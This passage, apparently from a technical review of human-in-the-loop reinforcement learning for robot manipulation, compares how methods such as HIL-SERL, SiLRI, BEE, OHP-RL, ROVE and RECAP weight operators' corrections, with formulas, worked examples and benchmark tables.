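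A separate experiment on the block-pushing task compared one skilled and one unskilled operator. Each operator trained one policy with SiLRI and one with HG-DAgger. Between 50 and 60 minutes, SiLRI's success rate held at around 74%. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end of the hour, but its confidence interval extended down to 40%. This suggests that pure imitation depends more on the operator's skill, although an interval based on two runs is very rough.

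This experiment didn't include HIL-SERL, so its comparison between real operators of known skill covers pure imitation and a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, but not the same-update treatment.

### Why HIL-SERL succeeds in one study and fails in two others

HIL-SERL's record of 100% on every skill seems inconsistent with its score of zero on the knot task. Luo and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning's advantage over HG-DAgger should grow as corrections get worse, yet HG-DAgger did far better on the knot task. The training conditions explain much of the discrepancy.

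| Study | Training | Variation | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, ten skills with takeovers | 18,000 to 108,000 steps | starting positions vary by 8 cm at most | 100% | 54% |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people | about 8,300 steps | same start and goal every time | about 70–80% | not tested |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues, four people | 8,000 or 12,000 steps | starting position varies | failed to learn | some success |
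| Zhao and colleagues, knot | 65 minutes | nearly 30 cm of movement in each direction, free rotation | 0% | 53% |

Training time is the clearest difference. HIL-SERL's ten skills with takeovers each took at least 18,000 steps, and half took 36,000 or more. The four people in the Q-OIL comparison stopped at 8,000 or 12,000 steps. On the knot task, the robot trained for about as long as HIL-SERL's quickest skills, but it had to grasp a soft object and carry it to a hook. The closest HIL-SERL skill, picking up a USB connector and plugging it in, took two and a half hours.

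A larger workspace makes a short training budget harder to manage. Earlier systems usually confined the robot to less than 10 cm of movement, according to Zhao and colleagues. Their knot task allowed about 27 by 29 by 28 cm, roughly 22 times the volume of a 10 cm cube, with no limits on rotation. They consider tight limits crucial for HIL-SERL and ConRFT, whose critics depend heavily on the robot's own experience. With SiLRI and HG-DAgger, the limits are mainly for safety, because imitation already steers the robot towards useful places. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the conditions extensively, but expect longer training to cope with more variation.

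The task itself must matter as well as the size of the workspace. The block-pushing task allowed only about a quarter more volume than the bin task, but HIL-SERL scored 27% on block pushing and 93% on the bin task. Every method had difficulty pushing the block.

Operator skill is harder to compare, since Luo and colleagues didn't measure it. HG-DAgger's scores offer a rough check, because a policy that only imitates can't do well if the corrections are bad. On the knot task, HG-DAgger reached 53% while HIL-SERL scored zero, with the same operator correcting both. The operator's corrections must have contained a good deal of useful information, so their quality alone probably doesn't explain HIL-SERL's failure. HIL-SERL more likely ran out of time to learn from them.

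The way people stepped in may have made this worse. Zhao and colleagues told operators to complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes, and again whenever it had failed five times in a row. A struggling learner would therefore get many of the long, successful takeovers that Luo and colleagues advise against. The rule was meant to make the comparison fair, but it could have put HIL-SERL at a disadvantage, though no one has tested this.

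Every one of these papers also reports that its own method performed best. HIL-SERL, Q-OIL, SiLRI and PVP each came first in their own tests, and ConRFT averaged 96% in its own study but scored zero on the knot. Researchers know their own system best and may choose shared settings that suit it. This bias is less likely to affect how a team ranks methods it borrowed from others. Teegavarapu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both borrowed HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, and both found HG-DAgger ahead early in training. At that stage a critic has had little time to learn, and even an imperfect correction is usually better than what the robot would have done.

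## Letting the weight of imitation depend on evidence

A fixed imitation weight can help early in training but do harm later. Lowering the weight on a schedule solves only part of the problem, because it treats good and bad corrections alike. Several methods instead compute a weight for each state or each correction. They differ mainly in where they get their evidence, and therefore in which mistakes they miss.

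### The Q-filter

The simplest rule drops the cloning term wherever the critic rates the agent's own action at least as highly as the person's. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, called this a *Q-filter*. They trained a simulated robot arm with 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, and argued that a plain cloning loss would keep tying the actor to the demonstrations even when it could do better. Their cloning loss is

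$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big],$$

where $a_i$ is the person's action and the last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The actor also has the usual $-Q$ term.

Suppose the peg needs to move 4 mm sideways, the person always moves it 2 mm, and the critic's value peaks at 4 mm and falls off evenly on both sides. While the actor moves the peg less than 2 mm, the person's action has the higher value, so the cloning term pulls the actor towards it. Once the actor passes 2 mm, the cloning term switches off and the $-Q$ term can move the actor the rest of the way to 4 mm. With a fixed weight, the cloning term would keep pulling the actor back towards 2 mm, and the actor would stop short of 4 mm.

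The filter adds to the $-Q$ term, which also pushes the actor towards highly valued actions but only follows the slope of the critic around the actor's current action. The filter compares two actions that may be far apart, so it can move the actor across a region where the critic is flat.

Nair and colleagues' robot learned to push a block about four times as fast as the same kind of learner without demonstrations, and it learned a pick-and-place task that the other learner always failed. It also learned to slide a puck to a target twice as fast, even though only 7 of the 100 demonstrations had succeeded. These gains come from the demonstrations and the cloning loss as well as the filter, so they don't show how much the filter added.

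### An unreliable critic at the worst moment

The filter depends on the critic's ranking, which is least reliable early in training, when the robot most needs help. Suppose lifting the peg is really worth 0.3 more than pressing down. If the critic's two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the filter rejects the lift 34% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it rejects the lift 2% of the time.

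The critic's errors probably also favour the agent. Training adjusts the actor to choose actions with high estimated values, so it tends to choose ones that the critic overrates. The person overrode the press, so the log has no outcome that would lower the press's estimated value.

Wrongly rejecting a correction does limited harm, because the critic still learns from it. The learner falls back on the same-update treatment in that state, with its slow start. If a poor correction is wrongly accepted, the actor copies it until the critic improves.

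On three simulated walking and running tasks, *Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience* (2021) compared the filter with a weight that simply decays over time. The filter did worse on all three, scoring 1,631 instead of 7,602 on one running task and 3,156 instead of 4,065 on a two-legged walking task. The paper's explanation is that the early critic is unreliable and the filter switches too abruptly. *SCAPE* (2021) also warns that on–off switching can make the actor's gradients oscillate and keep the policy from settling.

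One remedy is to add a tolerance, as in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023), where imitation stops only when the critic rates the agent's action better than the human's by more than a set amount $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an error that puts the press 0.01 ahead of the lift no longer cancels the correction, but the cloning term also keeps pulling the actor towards corrections that are up to 0.05 worse. Q-OIL's fixed bonus on human actions has a similar benefit and drawback. The framework also uses a cruder check that doesn't need a critic, adding only successful episodes to its demonstration buffer.

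Another remedy is to replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains several critics and treats their estimates for each action as a normal distribution. If the estimates for the two actions are independent, the probability that the person's action is better is

$$w = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2}}\right),$$

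where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the critics' estimates for each action and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 0.6 and 0.5 and both spreads are 0.5, the weight is 0.56. When the spreads shrink to 0.05, it rises to 0.92. An uncertain learner therefore imitates at about half strength, where the filter would effectively toss a coin.

The spread measures only how far the critics disagree. They learn from the same data and the same reward, so a faulty reward classifier can lead them all to the same wrong value. The weight will then be wrong even though the spread is small.

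### What happens after the correction

Even an accurate critic can undervalue a good correction, because it estimates the value of each action as if the robot's policy took over right afterwards. The person's lift helps only if someone then shifts and straightens the peg, which the robot can't yet do.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance* (2019), which learns from existing controllers instead of people, therefore adds a separate value estimate for the controller. The ordinary filter behaved much the same regardless of the controller's quality or the task's difficulty, while the version with the extra estimate adapted to both. A drawback of this version is that copying only the controller's first action may not help if that action is good only because of what the controller does next.

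Wang and Wang get a similar effect by fitting their critic to the returns in the log, which include whatever the person went on to do. At each sampled state, they compare the actor's current action with the logged one and train the actor towards the winner:

$$a^\star = \arg\max_{a \in \{\pi(s),\, a_{\log}\}} Q(s,a), \qquad L_\pi = \lVert \pi(s) - a^\star \rVert^2.$$

The loss has no $-Q$ term. When the actor's action scores higher, the loss is zero and the sample has no effect. The targets therefore never include new actions chosen only for their high Q-value, so anything better than the logged actions has to come from exploration. On a real USB insertion task, the method reached 99% success after 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%.

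Like multi-step returns, logged returns count the reward earned after a rescue toward the mistake that preceded it, so the robot's last press in the original peg episode has almost the same return as the person's lift. To distinguish the two actions, the critic needs other episodes in which nobody intervened or the person took longer to intervene.

Wang and Wang acknowledge that noisy early estimates can select poor targets, and they average several critics to reduce the noise. But they reject both score margins and soft weights, arguing that these would keep pulling a policy towards corrections it has already surpassed. That worry is reasonable late in training, but a margin or a soft weight seems safer early on.

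### Consistency as evidence: SiLRI

A learner can also judge corrections without a critic, by checking whether people do the same thing each time in similar states. This is the basis of SiLRI. Zhao and colleagues first fit a normal distribution to the actions in the demonstrations and takeovers. For each state, a network outputs an average human action $\beta(s)$ and a spread $\sigma_\beta(s)$. The robot's policy should then earn as much reward as possible while staying within a distance that depends on the spread:

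$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert \le \kappa\, \sigma_\beta(s) \ \text{ for every } s,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and $\kappa$ sets how loose the limit is.

To enforce the limit, another network learns a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda(s)$, which acts as a price for breaking the constraint. It minimises

$$-\lambda(s)\big(\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2 - \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s) - c\big),$$

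with $\kappa = 6$ and a little extra slack, $c = 0.1$. The price rises where the policy is too far from the person's average and falls towards zero elsewhere. The actor's loss is

$$\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2}{\lambda(s)+1}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda(s)+1$ doesn't change which action is best in a given state. It stops the states with large multipliers from dominating the batch.

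Suppose movement in each of six directions ranges from −1 to 1. In each of two states, the policy's action differs from the person's average action by 0.8 in one direction and matches it in the other five, so the squared distance is 0.64. The values of $\lambda$ in the table are examples of values that training might reach.

| | Approaching the hole | At the rim |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the corrections | 0.05 | 0.30 |
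| Tolerance, $6\sigma + 0.1$ | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| Squared distance minus tolerance | +0.24 | −1.26 |
| Multiplier | rises, say to 3 | falls, say to 0.1 |
| Weight on $-Q$ | 25% | 91% |
| Weight on imitation | 75% | 9% |

On a cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier rose above 1 early in training and later settled at about 0.3. It fell because the policy had moved closer to the person's actions. The multiplier's loss contains neither reward nor Q-values, so the shift in weight toward the critic was not a direct response to the critic improving.

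This is also the method's weak point, since a person can be consistently wrong. Suppose the person misreads the camera image every time and moves the peg left by 0.5, when moving it right by 0.5 would be best. With a spread of 0.05, the policy can move at most $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$ from the person's average, so it can move the peg only 0.13 to the right. If an improving critic pushes the policy further, the multiplier rises and pulls it back.

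A wide spread in operators' actions can also lead SiLRI to relax the imitation constraint when the corrections are good. For example, two operators may take different valid routes round an obstacle. Relaxing the constraint reduces the harmful pull towards the average of their routes, but it also gives the robot less help from two good corrections. SiLRI also relaxes the constraint in states that need precision, where the robot then has to rely mainly on reward, though SiLRI still learned the knot task.

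The network needs enough corrections in similar states to estimate the spread. Where someone has intervened only once or never, it extrapolates. Zhao and colleagues also found that the estimated spread could become very small during training, which would make the person look more consistent than they were, so they update the human model only after every 50 new human samples.

### Consistent in one direction, variable in another: BEE

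SiLRI averages the spread over all directions, but a person may be precise about height and careless about rotation. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives each direction its own tolerance. A frozen, pretrained vision-language-action model proposes a short sequence of movements, and a small policy network learns to adjust them. When a person takes over, the system stores the model's proposal alongside the person's action. A *correction model* then learns to predict the average and spread of the difference between the two in each direction.

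Adding the predicted average to the proposal gives a corrected action $\hat a$. The policy's action $a$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(a_j-\hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \le 0.3,$$

where $D$ is the number of action dimensions. A deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to the sum where the spread is 0.1, but only 1 where it is 0.3. On a phone-charging task, the real spread varied about threefold across the seven joints of the arm, so the weights varied by a factor of about nine. A state-dependent multiplier enforces the constraint, as in SiLRI.

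Zhao, Yan and colleagues compared BEE with RLT, which uses the same frozen model but replaces the model's stored proposal with the person's action. Each success rate below comes from three rounds of 20 trials.

| Task | Frozen model alone | RLT | BEE | Human control during training, RLT | Human control during training, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
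| Hanging a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26% | 27% |

A version with one tolerance per state matched BEE at phone charging but did far worse with the snack packet, which is good evidence that separate tolerances help on at least one hard task. SiLRI itself scored zero on the two tasks where it was tested, but it had to learn minute-long tasks from scratch in 45 or 90 episodes, so the result is weak evidence about its weighting rule.

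With the snack packet, using a correction model that didn't receive the stored proposal worked worse than training the policy directly on raw corrections. A correction is an adjustment to a particular proposal, so when the proposals are missing, variation in them looks like inconsistency in the person.

Copying corrections also did harm at phone charging, where training the pretrained model with DAgger on the operator's corrections cut its success rate from 90% to 63%. BEE's constraint avoids direct copying, but it has a worse version of SiLRI's weakness, because it constrains the policy most tightly in the directions where the person makes the same mistake every time. Zhao, Yan and colleagues also say that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse.

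### Preferring one action to another: OHP-RL

A takeover also shows that the person preferred one action to another. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store the person's action $a_p$ and the overridden action $a_w$. All executed actions get the same reinforcement-learning update, and the actor has an extra loss on takeover states, scaled by a constant:

$$\beta(s)\big(\lVert a-a_p\rVert - \lVert a-a_w\rVert\big), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s).$$

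Here $\beta(s)$ is a learned *gate* between 0 and 1. (In SiLRI, the same letter stood for the human policy.)

Unlike a cloning loss, the bracket doesn't penalize the policy for going further than the person did in the same direction. Suppose the robot proposed no sideways movement and the person moved the peg 2 mm. The bracket is 2 if the policy doesn't move the peg, 0 if it moves it 1 mm, and −2 if it moves it 2 mm. At 4 mm it is still −2, because beyond the person's action the distances to both actions grow equally. If 4 mm is best, the policy can go there without increasing this loss, whereas cloning would pull it back to 2 mm. But if the person overshot and moved the peg 6 mm, the loss would push the policy past the best action.

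The gate's target on takeover states comes from the critic:

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A(s)}}, \qquad A(s) = Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a),$$

where $\tilde a$ is a new action from the current policy, because the overridden one may be out of date. If the two actions have equal values, the target is 0.5. If the person's action is worse by 0.5, it is 0.38.

The reward is at most 1, so if the critic's values stay between 0 and 1, the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73. This range limits the harm a bad critic can do through the gate, but it also prevents a good critic from reducing the weight of a bad correction to zero.

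A second loss pulls the gate towards zero in states where the robot acts alone. If training batches contain equal numbers of takeover and autonomous steps from similar states, the gate settles at half its target. It can therefore fall well below 0.27 as people stop intervening in those states.

This second loss may matter more than the critic-based target. On a task of pressing a bell from above, a constant gate of 0.5 succeeded 76% of the time. Replacing the critic-based target with a constant 0.5, while still pulling the gate towards zero elsewhere, raised success to 100%. The full method also reached 100%, and the critic-based target cut the average time from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds. Mo and colleagues tested these variants on only this task.

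On harder tasks, OHP-RL succeeded 70% of the time at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. SiLRI reached 46% and 66%, and HIL-SERL 36% and 16%. Mo and colleagues then made the sandbag corrections deliberately coarse, so that the person moved the robot away from danger but not towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. This fits the form of the two loss functions, because coarse corrections carry more information about what to avoid than about exactly where to go.

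### Rating the progress that followed: ROVE

*ROVE* scores a correction by how much closer to success the robot was a moment later. Its value function rates states and takes no action as input, so it can also learn from ordinary videos of people doing the task. The researchers recorded 180 first-person videos per task, half of them failures. Without these videos, the value function gave a half-erased whiteboard too high a value.

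ROVE gives a penalty of 1 for each step and 500 for failure, with no added penalty for success. In an episode with a takeover, it applies the 500 penalty at the end of the operator's adaptation stage, after the robot's mistake and the operator's hesitation but before the recovery. This keeps a successful rescue from making the mistake look like a good action.

The value function is deliberately optimistic. When an outcome is better than the current estimate, its squared error gets a weight of 0.7, and when it is worse, 0.3. Suppose that half of the recordings from similar states finish in 40 more steps and half in 100. An ordinary average gives a value of −70, but ROVE's estimate settles at

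$$0.7 \times (-40) + 0.3 \times (-100) = -58.$$

Each group of 16 actions then gets an *advantage*, which compares the outcome with what the value function expected:

$$A = -16 + V(s_{t+16}) - V(s_t).$$

If an operator's movements raise the value from −58 to −30, the advantage is +12. If the operator hesitates and ends up where they started, the advantage is −16. ROVE labels the top 30% of action groups by advantage positive and the rest negative, whether they came from the person or the robot. The policy trains on all of them, with the label as an extra input. At run time, the system uses the difference between the policy's outputs under the two labels to steer the robot towards the better behaviour.

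Over three rounds of data collection and training, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster (30 trials). ROVE also did better on average than a filtered-cloning baseline that used the same value function but threw away low-rated segments, which suggests that labelled bad examples are worth keeping.

ROVE can detect a clumsy entry or a consistent mistake if it slows progress and the value function reflects this. But the threshold is relative, so the best 30% of actions in a batch count as positive even if all of them are poor. With optimistic value estimates, a few lucky recoveries can also raise the value of a state and make ordinary good actions from there look disappointing.

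### π*0.6 counts corrections as good by rule

RECAP, the recipe behind π*0.6, also trains a policy with an advantage label as an input. The loss is

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid I, s), \qquad I = \mathbf{1}[A(s,a) > \epsilon],$$

where $\alpha$ balances the two parts and $\epsilon$ is a threshold for each task. For the robot's own actions, the value function decides the label. For human corrections, the label is always positive, so the robot may learn to repeat a person's mistake even where the value function rated it poorly.

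In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Amin and colleagues call this rule reasonable on the assumption that "human experts always provide good corrective actions", though they also say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. The July 2026 conference version describes the rule as a deliberate choice and compares it to DAgger's treatment of the expert. Amin and colleagues also note there that they could have derived the labels from the estimated advantages, and they list the labelling scheme among the choices that may not be optimal.

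RECAP's results don't show whether the rule does harm. Its T-shirt-folding policy improved over two rounds without any corrections, while each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous trials and 360 with takeovers. The closest test is in *ROVE*, whose RECAP baseline used the same robot data and reward labels as ROVE but kept the fixed rule for human actions after the adaptation stage. ROVE did better on average, but its value function also had a different training objective, so the labelling rule may explain only part of the difference.

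### Which poor corrections each method can catch

All six methods below need a task reward to train the policy, but they don't all use it to judge the person.

| Method | What sets the weight or label | Needs repeated corrections | Needs the overridden proposal | Can discount a consistent mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-filter | critic's values for two actions | no | no | yes, once the critic ranks them correctly |
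| SiLRI | spread of human actions | yes | no | no |
| BEE | spread in each direction | yes | yes, from the frozen model | no |
| OHP-RL | critic's values, and how often people step in | no | yes | partly |
| ROVE | progress over the next 16 steps | no | no | yes, if it slows or prevents success |
| RECAP | fixed rule for human actions | no | no | no |

Random errors in corrections are easier to handle than hesitation at the start of a takeover. SiLRI and BEE loosen their constraints when corrections scatter, and a Q-filter can reject the worst ones individually. But if every operator pauses in the same way, SiLRI will treat the pause as reliable. A Q-filter has to detect the roughly 1% drop in value from waiting one step. ROVE looks 16 steps ahead, so the lost value has time to add up. The steps before a late takeover contain no human action to weight, so the learner has to find the mistake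 from its value estimates.

A weight based on the critic can also discount a good correction if the person stepped in for a reason that the reward leaves out. In the bell task, a policy trained without the preference loss often moved sideways close to the bell, which risked tipping it over. OHP-RL's gate was high in that region, where sideways approaches were most likely to fail and the reward could reflect that risk. But if the reward doesn't penalize scratches, the critic will rate a gentler, slower insertion lower, and a Q-filter will stop the robot from copying it.
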